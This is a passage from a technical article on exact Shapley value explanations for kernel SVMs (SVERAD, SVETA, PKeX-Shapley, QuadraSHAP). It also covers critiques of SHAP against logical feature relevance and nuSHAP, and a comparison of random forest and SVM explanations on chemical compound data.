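| Both shared features and feature 5 | 1 | 1/4 | −0.239 | −0.0597 |

The contributions add up to about −0.066. Feature 5 gets the same score, feature 2 gets 0, and the five scores sum to the kernel value of 0.368.

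The double sum has D(I + 1) terms. It is longest when half of all features are shared and the other half differ, so the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of support vectors times the square of the number of features. Fingerprints rarely come close to this limit. In the 5,487-position fingerprint that Mastropietro and colleagues used, U was on average about a hundredth of the number of positions.

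The efficiency and symmetry axioms provide a shortcut. The shared features get I/U in total, and the D differing features split the rest of the kernel value equally:

$$\phi_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1}{D}\Bigl(e^{-\gamma D}-\frac{I}{U}\Bigr)$$

In the example, this again gives (0.368 − 0.5)/2 = −0.066, but without summing over coalitions. It only requires counting the shared and differing features.

The score of 0 for features missing from both vectors is a choice. The RBF kernel treats a feature that both vectors lack the same as one that both have, since the vectors agree on it either way. SVERAD distinguishes them, because it counts a coalition as empty if it contains only features that both vectors lack. Recoding feature 2 as its negation gives both vectors a 1 in that position. The kernel value is still 0.368, but there are now three shared features, which get 0.2 each, and the differing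 ones get −0.116 each. SVERAD scores therefore depend on which state of a feature is coded as 0, even though the method uses no all-zero baseline.

For the whole machine, an absent feature gets its score only from the support vectors that have it, because the instance differs from them in that feature. Support vectors that also lack the feature contribute 0. Feldmann and Bajorath note that earlier methods for weighting features in support vector machines could score only present features.

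### SVETA and the Tanimoto kernel

The Tanimoto similarity of two compounds is I/(I + D), the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. A coalition with i shared and d differing features has the value i/(i + d). This ratio is undefined for an empty coalition, so Feldmann and Bajorath set it to 0. The binomial counts and weights are the same as in SVERAD. For the vectors x and y above, each shared feature gets 0.431, each differing feature gets −0.181, and the total is 0.5. Feature 2, which both vectors lack, gets 0. This is less a matter of choice than in SVERAD, because the Tanimoto similarity ignores such features.

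These sums also have a short form, because the average proportion of shared features in a random coalition is the same for every size above zero. If H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/U, and U is at least 2,

$$\phi_{\text{shared}}=\frac{1}{U}\Bigl(1+\frac{D\,(H-1)}{U-1}\Bigr),\qquad \phi_{\text{diff}}=-\frac{I\,(H-1)}{U\,(U-1)}$$

Under SVETA, a differing feature therefore never gets a positive score. SVERAD lacks this property. A differing feature that joins the empty coalition raises the RBF worth from 0 to e^(−γ), which is close to 1 if γ is small. Consider two compounds that share 15 features and differ in 40, with γ = 0.005:

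| | SVERAD | SVETA |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel value | 0.819 | 0.273 |
| Score of each shared feature | 0.018 | 0.067 |
| Score of each differing feature | 0.014 | −0.018 |

Every difference between the compounds lowers the RBF kernel value, yet SVERAD gives each difference a positive share of the similarity. This happens whenever e^(−γD) is greater than I/U. The example is plausible, since a union of 55 features is about a hundredth of 5,487 and Mastropietro and colleagues used γ = 0.005 to compare pairs of compounds.

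### From distances to log odds

The distance from the boundary has no natural unit. Both papers therefore convert it with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers A and B to data so that

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{A\cdot\text{dist}(x)+B}}$$

estimates the probability of the positive class. The log odds are then −A·dist(x) − B, a linear function of the distance. Each feature's score for the log odds is its score for the distance multiplied by −A, and the constants combine to −(Ab + B). This does not work for the probability, which is not linear in the distance.

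Both papers call the combined constant the "expected value", by analogy with SHAP. SHAP's expected value is an average output, whereas this constant is the output for a hypothetical instance with no similarity to any support vector, where every kernel value is 0. No actual instance meets this condition with an RBF kernel, whose values are never exactly 0. The constant can therefore be far from the average output, and an auditor who compares the "expected values" of a support vector machine and a random forest is comparing two different reference points.

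### The same kernel value under other rules

In a baseline game, leaving out features changes only the instance, and the support vector stays complete. For the vectors x and y with σ = 1, let x be the instance and y the support vector.

If the reference is all zeros, it differs from y in four features and has a kernel value of e⁻² = 0.135. Replacing its values with x's changes only features 1 and 4 and raises the kernel value to 0.368. The two features affect the kernel value equally, so each gets half the increase, or 0.116.

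If the reference is all ones, the starting input differs from y only in feature 2 and has a kernel value of 0.607. Features 1 and 4 are 1 in both the instance and the reference, so they get 0. Changing feature 2 to 0 makes the input match y on that feature, so feature 2 gets 0.259. Changing features 3 and 5 to 0 makes the input differ from y on those features, so each gets −0.249.

Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, define another game. A product kernel multiplies one factor per feature, and the RBF kernel is of this kind:

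$$K(x,x')=\prod_j k_j(x_j,x'_j),\qquad k_j(x_j,x'_j)=e^{-\gamma(x_j-x'_j)^2}$$

The PKeX-Shapley method leaves out a feature by replacing its factor with 1. For the RBF kernel, every non-empty coalition of shared and differing features has the same worth as in SVERAD, but the empty coalition is worth 1 for each kernel value instead of 0. In the example, the two differing features split the drop from 1 to 0.368 equally, so each gets −0.316.

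| | SVERAD | All-zero baseline | All-one baseline | Factors set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything left out | 0 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 1 |
| Features 1 and 4 (in both vectors) | 0.25 each | 0.116 each | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 (in neither) | 0 | 0 | 0.259 | 0 |
| Features 3 and 5 (only in y) | −0.066 each | 0 | −0.249 each | −0.316 each |
| Kernel value | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

All four columns contain exact values. The instance lacks features 2, 3 and 5, and the columns differ in which of these absences matter, if any, and by how much.

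The last column also shows how SVERAD's empty coalition affects the scores. Lowering its worth from 1 to 0 adds 1 to the credit of whichever shared or differing feature arrives first. Each of these features arrives first equally often, so each gets 1/U more than in the game of Mohammadi and colleagues. Here 1/U is 0.25, so 0 becomes 0.25 and −0.316 becomes −0.066.

The extra credit can reverse the sign of an absent feature's score. Suppose a machine has two support vectors with equal weights of 1 and no constant. The positive one is y, the negative one is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), and the instance is x again. The output is 0.368 − 0.135 = 0.233. Adding feature 2 to x would bring it closer to the negative support vector and further from the positive one, lowering the output to 0. The absence of feature 2 therefore supports the positive class. With factors set to 1, the absence gets a score of 0.216.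 SVERAD gives it −0.034, which wrongly implies that the absence supports the negative class. The negative score results from the definition of the game, not from numerical error.

### Product kernels in polynomial time

Setting a left-out feature's factor to 1 requires no background data, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe the rule as natural for product kernels because 1 is the neutral element of multiplication. However, the RBF factor is 1 when the instance and the support vector have the same value, so the rule treats every left-out feature as if the instance matched the support vector. This amounts to a baseline game in which the reference input is the support vector itself, so the reference differs from one support vector to the next and no single input has all the reference values.

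The computation resembles the one for trees. Let zⱼ be the factor of feature j for one support vector, and let e_q be the sum of the products of all sets of q factors, leaving out feature i. With d features, the score of feature i for that kernel value is

$$\phi_i=(z_i-1)\sum_{q=0}^{d-1}\frac{q!\,(d-q-1)!}{d!}\,e_q$$

because adding feature i to a coalition multiplies its worth by zᵢ. The sums e_q are the coefficients of a polynomial with one factor 1 + zⱼs for each other feature j.

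In a tree, the degree of such a polynomial is at most the tree's depth, which is often below 15. For a support vector machine, the degree is one less than the number of features, and methods that recover the coefficients by interpolation become inaccurate. Mohammadi and colleagues tested one such method with 50 features, and the sum of its scores differed from the correct total by about 3 × 10¹⁰. Their method builds the polynomial from both ends of the feature list and combines the two parts, so it never has to remove a factor. With 1,000 features, it took less than three seconds per explanation, and the sum of its scores was off by about 10⁻¹².

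The total time is proportional to d²n for d features and n support vectors. The "linear time" in the paper's title refers to the average time per feature. SVERAD's published formula has the same quadratic bound, but PKeX-Shapley also works for features that are not binary and for kernels with a different σ for each feature. PKeX-Shapley does not cover the Tanimoto kernel, which is a ratio of counts, not a product. *Machine learning models with distinct Shapley value explanations decouple feature attribution* introduces a framework for computing exact values for support vector machines with four kernels.

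### Is SHAP's approximation to blame?

Both chemistry papers compare their exact values with SHAP's and find limited agreement. They ran two tests on kernel values alone, without a trained classifier. One used 20 random vectors with 15 features, and the other used pairs drawn from 50 compounds. The table gives mean Pearson correlations, averaged after a Fisher transformation, with their standard deviations:

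| | SVETA and SHAP (Tanimoto) | SVERAD and SHAP (RBF) |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with 15 features | 0.82 ± 0.25 | 0.72 ± 0.43 |
| Pairs from 50 compounds | 0.65 ± 0.29 | 0.36 ± 0.18 |

Mastropietro and colleagues write that the 0.72 reflects "the underlying local approximation of SHAP values". They conclude from the 0.36 that SHAP has a limited ability to explain RBF similarities and that exact values are preferable. As further support, they enumerated all coalitions for the 15-feature vectors and got the same scores as SVERAD, to within 10⁻¹⁰. This confirms that SVERAD correctly computes the Shapley values of its own game, but it cannot show that KernelSHAP was estimating values for the same game.

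KernelSHAP and SVERAD use different games. KernelSHAP replaces the instance's absent features with values from background data, keeps the support vector complete, and starts from an average output. SVERAD deletes features from both vectors and starts from 0. Feldmann and Bajorath point to part of this difference in their paper on the Tanimoto kernel, where they used the remaining 18 vectors or 48 compounds as SHAP's background. They attribute the low agreement to the fact that masking a feature with a background value affects a coalition differently from omitting it, but they still describe the SHAP values as approximations of limited accuracy. For the RBF kernel, the claim that the methods disagree at least partly because their games differ is an inference from the definitions.

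The five-feature example shows that correlations this low can occur even between exact values. Across the five features, SVERAD's scores correlate at 0.99 with those from the all-zero baseline but at only 0.36 with those from the all-one baseline. Neither calculation uses sampling or local approximation. The match with the reported 0.36 is a coincidence.

A similar calculation is possible for the 15-feature test, where Mastropietro and colleagues set γ to 1. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a roughly average pair of vectors shares four features, differs in seven and lacks the other four. For such a pair, SVERAD gives each shared feature 0.091, each differing feature −0.052 and each feature missing from both 0. The RBF kernel treats agreement on a 1 and agreement on a 0 alike. The exact marginal game, with a background in which all combinations of values are equally likely,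 therefore gives all eight agreements the same positive score and all seven differences the same negative score. Whatever the sizes of these two scores, their correlation with SVERAD's is 0.83, so even a perfect version of KernelSHAP would reach only 0.83 for this pair. Sampling error may explain some of the gap between that figure and the reported average of 0.72, but a background of only a few random vectors would also lower the correlation.

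Mohammadi and colleagues measured sampling error separately. They trained support vector machines with an RBF kernel to predict a number, then compared exact values with estimates from a regression like KernelSHAP's on the same game. With 10 features, the relative error was about 0.005 after 200 sampled coalitions. With 50 features, it was still above 1 after 10,000 coalitions and fell to about 0.05 only after 100,000. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement with 15 features, but it could be a serious problem with thousands.

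For the pairs of compounds, both causes probably contribute. The fingerprint has 5,487 positions, so KernelSHAP can sample only a tiny fraction of the coalitions. But the two games can also give the same feature scores with different signs. In the marginal game, a feature on which the instance and the support vector differ can never get a positive score, because fixing it at its actual value either lowers the similarity or leaves it unchanged. SVERAD gives such features positive scores in cases like the pair with 15 shared and 40 differing features. More sampling would not remove this difference. In a later classification experiment by Mastropietro and colleagues, KernelSHAP almost reproduced TreeExplainer's values for a random forest with the same fingerprint, as one would expect when both methods compute the marginal game.

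Later work has not separated the two causes. Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, compared KernelSHAP with SVETA, SVERAD and other model-specific methods on compounds active against ten proteins, and found little agreement between the explanations. They state that all SHAP variants draw left-out features from background data, yet they cite the earlier tests as evidence of how well SHAP approximates exact Shapley values. Mohammadi and colleagues also mix the causes in another experiment, where only 17 of 50 features influenced the outcome. PKeX-Shapley recovered those 17 as well as or better than several estimators, but the estimators used 100 background points, so they differed from it in both game and accuracy.

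A more recent method makes it possible to separate the causes. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, compute exact values for products in the baseline game, the marginal game with a finite background, and the game with factors set to 1. If feature j contributes the factor aⱼ when it is in the coalition and cⱼ when it is left out, its score in a single product is

$$\phi_i=(a_i-c_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}\bigl[(1-t)\,c_j+t\,a_j\bigr]\,dt$$

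The variable t is the probability that each other feature is already in the coalition, and averaging over t gives every coalition its Shapley weight. The integrand is a polynomial, so a weighted sum of its values at about d/2 well-chosen points equals the integral exactly, apart from rounding. In a survival analysis with 396,065 features, the method took about five minutes per explanation on a graphics processor.

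For an RBF support vector machine, the marginal game has one product for each pair of a support vector and a background row. An auditor can compute the exact marginal Shapley values with the same background that KernelSHAP uses. These values differ from KernelSHAP's scores by the approximation error and from SVERAD's scores by the effect of changing the game.

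## When exact values misstate which features matter

An exact calculation can still mislead an auditor if the game measures something other than what the auditor wants to know. Huang and Marques-Silva checked SHAP's estimates against exact values and found that the exact values often conflicted with a logical test of which features a prediction depends on. With Olivier Létoffé, they have since argued that the usual Shapley values misrepresent feature importance, and proposed a different game. Their examples use the uniform game, which averages the output over all combinations of values for the left-out features.

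### Sufficient reasons and relevant features

A set of features S is sufficient for a prediction if keeping those features at their values in the instance x guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take:

$$f(x_S,\,r_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for every possible input } r$$

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that loses this guarantee if any feature is removed. The critics call it an abductive explanation. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise.

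In one of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples, the classifier outputs x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. The instance (1, 1, 1) has output 1 and two sufficient reasons. Features 1 and 2 together guarantee the output, and so do features 2 and 3, because the value of x₁ makes no difference when x₂ and x₃ are both 1. All three features are therefore relevant. The instance (1, 0, 1) has output 0, and its only sufficient reason consists of features 1 and 2, so feature 3 is irrelevant.

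A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values, if free to change, allow a different prediction. For (1, 1, 1), these sets are {2} and {1, 3}. Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and a feature occurs in some sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation.

Relevance is connected to adversarial examples, which are altered versions of an instance that get a different prediction. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that if an adversarial example changes an irrelevant feature, some subset of its other changes is enough to change the prediction. Minimal adversarial examples therefore never change irrelevant features. The critics also appeal to Occam's razor. Any sufficient set that includes an irrelevant feature contains a smaller sufficient set without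 it, so they see no reason to mention the feature in an explanation or give it a nonzero score.

### Scores that disagree with relevance

Take the classifier f = x₁ OR NOT x₂ and the instance (1, 1). Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1. Fixing x₂ at 1 does not, because the output then equals x₁. The only sufficient reason is {1}, which makes feature 2 irrelevant. The worths in the uniform game are

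$$v(\varnothing)=\tfrac34,\quad v(\{1\})=1,\quad v(\{2\})=\tfrac12,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1$$

and the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\tfrac34\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-\tfrac12\bigr)=\tfrac38,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac12-\tfrac34\bigr)+\tfrac12(1-1)=-\tfrac18$$

The −1/8 correctly reflects the effect of x₂ when x₁ is unknown, though it is misleading by the critics' standard. Inputs with x₂ = 0 always give an output of 1, so learning that x₂ = 1 rules them out and lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2. Once x₁ is known, x₂ has no effect. The score is the average of these two changes, −1/4 and 0, and it misleads only a reader who takes it to mean that this prediction depends on x₂.

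Other common games do not remove the disagreement. With an all-zero baseline, the two scores are 1/2 and −1/2, so the irrelevant feature's score has the same magnitude as the relevant one's. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) also conclude in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* that baseline games give unsatisfactory results.

Exact Shapley values can also misstate whether absent features matter. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if at least one of four features is present, and an instance that has only feature 4. That feature alone guarantees the output, so the three absences are irrelevant. But in the uniform game, feature 4 gets about 0.234 and each absence gets about −0.057, because each absence removes one way the output could have been 1.

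A relevant feature can get a score of 0, as the switch does for the instance (1, 1, 1), where features 2 and 3 get 3/8 and 1/8. Knowing the switch's position raises the expected output by 1/4 if only feature 2 is known, lowers it by 1/4 if only feature 3 is known, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The two effects have equal weight and cancel. This is consistent with the null player axiom, which requires every null player to get a score of 0 but allows other features to get 0 too. The switch is a counterexample to the view, which the critics attribute to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, that a score of 0 indicates no contribution.

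Exact Shapley values can also rank an irrelevant feature above the relevant ones. In the four-feature tree for which Marques-Silva and Huang print the whole calculation, the output is 1 if feature 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present. The instance lacks all four features. The absence of features 2, 3 and 4 guarantees the output of 0, and no other sufficient reason exists, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet its score of 0.172 is the largest in absolute value, compared with −0.120 for each of the others. The score is positive because the absence of feature 1 keeps an output of 1 possible, even though the actual output is 0.

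An auditor who ranks features by the size of their scores would put feature 1 first, even though changing it alone could not affect this prediction. Checking the sign helps here, because the positive score means that the absence of feature 1 pushes the output up, away from 0, but it does not always help. In a four-feature function from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, an irrelevant feature has a score of 1/12 for the instance (0, 0, 1, 1), while a relevant one has a score of 0.

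### When the labels are numbers

The critics' most striking examples have more than two labels. Consider a classifier with two binary features and these outputs:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the instance (1, 1), x₁ again fixes the output and x₂ is irrelevant. The worths are 1.5 with nothing known, 1 with x₁ known, 0.5 with x₂ known and 1 with both known. The Shapley values are therefore

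$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.5-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=-0.5$$

The feature that fixes the prediction gets nothing, and the irrelevant one gets the whole total.

If the class labels are category names, this calculation averages them as if they were quantities. Renaming class 4 as class 2 changes the scores to 0.25 and −0.25, although the classifier still groups its inputs the same way. Practitioners usually avoid this by explaining the output for one class. If the output is 1 for class 1 and 0 for any other class, the classifier in the table reduces to f = x₁, and the scores are 0.5 and 0. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) themselves call the expected value ill-defined for categorical classes, but they count this as a flaw in SHAP's definition.

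Sometimes the labels are quantities. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) computes Shapley values for a three-feature tree with outputs of 0, 1, 4 and 7. In the paper's example, a college uses the tree to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up, and feature 1 records whether the student is an honours student. The tree predicts 1 for every honours student. For an honours student who comes from an urban household and studies science, the Shapley values are 0 for honours status, 0.083 for the household and −0.5 for the field of study.

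In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) acknowledge that examples with numeric labels may look artificial. They address this more systematically by replacing the 4 and the 0 in the table with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. For any α other than 0, the scores at (1, 1) are 0 and α. The table is the case α = −1/2. With α = 1/4, the outputs are −0.5, 1 and 1.5, which could be the predictions of a regression model (a model that predicts a number).

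When a model outputs a number, a feature's relevance depends partly on the tolerance δ someone chooses for treating two outputs as the same. With a tolerance of 0.25, feature 2 is irrelevant at (1, 1). *Towards trustable SHAP scores* gives a tolerance of 0.5 for this model. Fixing x₂ at 1 keeps the output at 1 or 1.5, which is within that tolerance, so feature 2 is then a sufficient reason by itself.

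The critics then extend the result to models with a continuous range of outputs. In one such model, the features x₁ and x₂ both lie between −0.5 and 1.5. The output is x₁ if x₁ is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it is x₂ + 1 if x₂ is at least 0.5, and x₂ − 2 if not. At (1, 1), x₁ alone determines the output, yet its score is 0 while x₂ scores 0.5. Because this model's output jumps at certain inputs, they also construct a Lipschitz-continuous model, whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. They argue that the problem remains even if the model is smoothed to make it differentiable as many times as one likes.

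These constructions answer the objection about class labels, but they do not show that the scores misdescribe the game. In the family with α, knowing x₁ moves the expected output up by α if x₂ is unknown and down by α if x₂ is known, so the average effect is 0. The exact cancellation also depends on the uniform distribution. If x₂ were 1 in 60% of inputs, independently of x₁, the scores for the table would be 0.1 for feature 1 and −0.4 for the irrelevant feature, so feature 1 would still rank lower in absolute value.

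### How often the disagreement occurs

The critics checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features with an output of 0 or 1. In more than 99% of them, an irrelevant feature got a non-zero score. In more than 55%, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest score of all. None reproduced the pattern in the table of numeric labels, where every relevant feature gets 0 and every irrelevant one gets a non-zero score.

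The 99% figure is less alarming than it looks because a feature that is irrelevant to one prediction usually affects the output for other inputs, and the uniform game averages over those inputs. Reversed rankings matter more to an auditor. But the percentages are of functions, each with 16 instances, so the share of predictions with a reversed ranking can be much smaller. The count also weights all functions equally, whereas training selects functions that fit data.

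Huang and Marques-Silva proved that examples of this problem exist for any number of features above a small minimum. One construction starts with a classifier and adds a feature whose absence lets more inputs produce an output of 1. Those inputs must be far enough from the instance that they create no new contrastive explanation. If the instance has the added feature, the feature is irrelevant there, but knowing that it is present still lowers the expected output. The proof does not establish how common such classifiers are among trained ones, but Huang and Marques-Silva also report some of the same disagreements in publicly available decision trees.

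### Scoring whether a coalition fixes the prediction

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula, which the critics do not blame, and change the value function. Their simplest proposal replaces the classifier's output with 1 if the prediction matches the one for the instance and 0 if it differs, and averages as before. For the table of numeric labels, this gives scores of 0.5 and 0, as explaining a single class does.

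The change requires little extra computation, because the SHAP package can run on the new output. On six small trees from the critics' earlier case studies, SHAP's estimates gave an irrelevant feature a larger score than a relevant one for 43 of 112 instances, and the modified version did so for none. But a classifier that already outputs 0 or 1 gets the same scores as before, with all signs reversed if the prediction is 0. For f = x₁ OR NOT x₂, the scores are still 3/8 and −1/8. In the four-feature tree, the irrelevant feature still has the largest score.

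Their main proposal drops the averaging:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the features are added one at a time, exactly one of them turns an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one. A feature's corrected score is the proportion of orderings in which it does this. In 1954, Shapley and Martin Shubik measured voting power the same way, by how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

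The corrected score is 0 for irrelevant features and positive for relevant ones. Adding a relevant feature to the rest of its sufficient reason raises the worth from 0 to 1. Conversely, if a feature makes some coalition sufficient, the enlarged coalition must contain a sufficient reason that includes the feature. The next table compares the two kinds of score:

| Classifier and instance | Sufficient reasons | Scores in the uniform game | Corrected scores |
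|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR NOT x₂ at (1, 1) | {1} | 3/8, −1/8 | 1, 0 |
| Numeric labels at (1, 1) | {1} | 0, −0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Switch at (1, 1, 1) | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Four-feature tree, all features absent | {2, 3, 4} | 0.172, then −0.120 each | 0, then 1/3 each |

The corrected scores for the switch equal the shares in Shapley's glove game, with feature 2 as the left glove. In the last row, three absent features share all the credit. Recoding a feature as its negation would not change any corrected score, because sufficiency does not depend on which state is coded as 1.

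Létoffé and colleagues also define a game in which a coalition is worth 1 if changing its features can alter the prediction. Each feature gets the same score in this game as in the one based on sufficiency. A coalition can alter the prediction exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient for it, so a feature contributes the same amount in one game as it does in the other when the features are added in reverse order. A feature's corrected score therefore measures both its part in guaranteeing the prediction and its part in making a change possible.

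### What the corrected scores leave out

Corrected scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counts against a prediction. They also always add up to 1, whether the output is close to the average or far from it. Suppose a classifier assigns an instance to the positive class if 2x₁ − 3x₂ is above 0. At (1, 0), neither feature's value alone guarantees the positive class, so each feature gets 1/2. Each would still get 1/2 if the weight on x₂ were −300 instead of −3. An auditor who wants to know how strongly the classifier responds to each feature would need a different measure.

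A score of 0 also applies only to the prediction being explained. In f = x₁ OR NOT x₂, feature 2 is irrelevant at (1, 1) but decides the output whenever x₁ = 0. Its score of −1/8 in the uniform game at least shows that the classifier uses the feature for some inputs.

A set of features is sufficient only if it guarantees the prediction on every possible input that shares its values, however unrealistic. A coalition that fixes the prediction on all but one of a billion such inputs has value 0, the same as one with no influence. In a molecular fingerprint, most combinations of the left-out positions describe no real compound, yet any of them can make a coalition insufficient. Two classifiers that agree on all real compounds can therefore have different sufficient reasons, much as they can have different scores in the marginal game.

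### The cost, and nuSHAP

Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing corrected scores is NP-hard even for deterministic decomposable circuits, for which Shapley values in the uniform game can be computed in polynomial time. Huang and Marques-Silva had already argued that no efficient algorithm can identify the relevant features for these circuits unless P = NP, which gave reason to expect this result, since a score that is 0 exactly for the irrelevant features identifies the relevant ones. Corrected scores are easy to compute from a truth table, but the table doubles in size with every added feature.

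With the new game, an auditor can also no longer score a forest's trees separately and average the results, because the forest's sufficient sets are not an average of the trees' sufficient sets. Finding one sufficient reason is often practical, but the corrected scores depend on all of them together. For finding one, Marques-Silva lists polynomial-time methods for decision trees and methods that work well in practice for random forests, even though the problem is hard in theory.

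The critics' tool, nuSHAP, therefore estimates the corrected scores and checks sufficiency against a sample of inputs. A coalition counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the instance on the coalition's features gets the same prediction. Checking one coalition this way takes polynomial time and works for any classifier, but Létoffé and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the exact scores.

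An example from Marques-Silva shows how much the scores can depend on the sample. The sample has seven inputs with four binary features, and the instance (1, 1, 1, 1) has an output of 1. The inputs with an output of 0 are (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). All of them lack feature 1, and none has both feature 2 and feature 4. Within the sample, {1} and {2, 4} are therefore both sufficient reasons, and the corrected scores are 2/3, 1/6, 0 and 1/6. But all seven outputs are also consistent with a classifier that outputs x₁. Features 2 and 4 never affect that classifier's output, so their scores should be 0. Adding (0, 1, 1, 1), which differs from the instance only in feature 1, to the sample would correct the error.

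Marques-Silva points out that an auditor can run the classifier on as many further inputs as needed, but this is harder with thousands of features. If no other input in the sample matches the instance on a coalition's features, the coalition counts as sufficient by default. In a sample of real compounds, a few dozen fingerprint positions may single out the instance, and the scores then reflect how unusual its features are more than how the classifier works. The same shortage of matching data affects estimates of the conditional game.

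Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP's scores with those of the SHAP package on tabular data, using 50 instances per dataset, and found essentially no correlation. They take this as further evidence against SHAP, but the two tools estimate the Shapley values of different games, so their scores could differ even if both were accurate.

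## Two equally accurate classifiers compared on chemical compounds

Siemers and Bajorath trained random forests and support vector machines on the same tasks and data. They took seven activity classes from the public database ChEMBL. Each class was a set of 1,090 to 1,988 compounds known to act on one protein. The proteins were enzymes and receptors, such as acetylcholinesterase and cyclooxygenase-2. For each of the 21 pairs of classes, a classifier had to decide which of the two proteins a compound acts on. To keep the tasks comparable, Siemers and Bajorath left out four other classes whose compounds stood out most clearly from the rest.

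The training sets came in 12 sizes, from 10 compounds to 1,440, half of them from each class. Ten random draws for each size and pair gave 2,520 training sets. Training one forest and one support vector machine on each set produced 5,040 models. Within a trial, every model was tested on the same 200 compounds.

The main measure of accuracy was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between predicted and true labels. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN the numbers of false ones,

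$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The performance measure is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for random ones. With only 10 training compounds, the median was already about 0.6. Once the training sets reached 250 compounds, it levelled off at about 0.97 for both methods, which corresponds to three or four errors among 200 test compounds.

### Same accuracy, partly different errors

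Siemers and Bajorath also recorded whether each method classified each test compound correctly at each of the 12 training sizes. With 21 pairs, ten trials and 200 test compounds, each method has 42,000 records, each covering all 12 sizes. The last column counts the cases in which both methods had the same result at every size.

| Record across the 12 sizes | Random forest | Support vector machine | Identical in both |
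|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 30,865 | 30,003 | 27,318 |
| Wrong at first, right at the end | 7,894 | 7,977 | 3,861 |
| Right at first, wrong at the end | 50 | 71 | 13 |
| Always wrong | 187 | 136 | 107 |
| Variable | 3,004 | 3,813 | 467 |

Overall, 76% of the records are identical, which supports describing the predictions as nearly indistinguishable. But most of that agreement comes from easy compounds. Where the forest made at least one error, the support vector machine had the same record in only 40% of cases. Requiring identical records is strict, since one method may need only slightly more data than the other to get a compound right. Even so, these counts are evidence that the two methods learn differently, and that evidence doesn't depend on the choice of Shapley game.

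### Cumulative values and contribution patterns

Siemers and Bajorath computed the scores with TreeExplainer for the forests and with SVETA for the support vector machines, which used the Tanimoto kernel. They defined two kinds of cumulative Shapley value. The instance-based kind, written cs, is the sum of the scores of one compound's present features or of its absent features. The feature-based kind is a sum for one feature across many compounds. To calculate it, they divided each compound's scores by the sum of their absolute values, so that every compound counts equally, and then added up the feature's scores over the compounds that have it or over those that lack it. Both kinds include only correctly predicted compounds.

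In the forests, the instance-based values showed two arrangements. For some pairs, present features accounted for the correct predictions in one class, and absent features accounted for them in the other. For other pairs, present and absent features contributed about equally in both classes. In the support vector machines, present features supported the correct class while absent ones opposed it or had little effect. The predictions were still correct because the present features had the larger total. Siemers and Bajorath sorted these arrangements into three contribution patterns:

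| Pattern | Random forests | Support vector machines |
|---|---|---|
| Present *or* absent features | Present features decide one class, absent features the other | Not observed |
| Present *and* absent features | Both support the correct class | In one class, present features support it and absent ones oppose it |
| Only present features | Not observed | Present features support the correct class in both classes |

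A forest and a support vector machine could both show the middle pattern even though absent features supported the correct class in one model and opposed it in the other.

To assign patterns systematically, Siemers and Bajorath defined a feature contribution score for each class and model. It is the median cumulative value of the present features minus that of the absent ones:

$$f_{cs}=\widetilde{cs}_{\text{present}}-\widetilde{cs}_{\text{absent}}$$

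The score is positive when present features matter more and negative when absent features do. For each pair and method, correlating this score with the MCC across all models gives one correlation per class. The two correlations were then added, using absolute values for the forests and signed values for the support vector machines, and the sum was compared with a threshold of 1. The pattern therefore depends on how the balance between present and absent features changes as a model becomes more accurate, and only indirectly on the size of the scores.

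| Pairs | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Present and absent | Only present |
| 8 | Present or absent | Present and absent |
| 2 | Present or absent | Only present |

No pair had the same pattern for both methods. The forests had only the first two patterns and the support vector machines only the last two, so the only possible match was "present and absent". If the two methods' patterns were unrelated, about four of the 21 pairs would be expected to match, so finding none is some evidence of a systematic difference.

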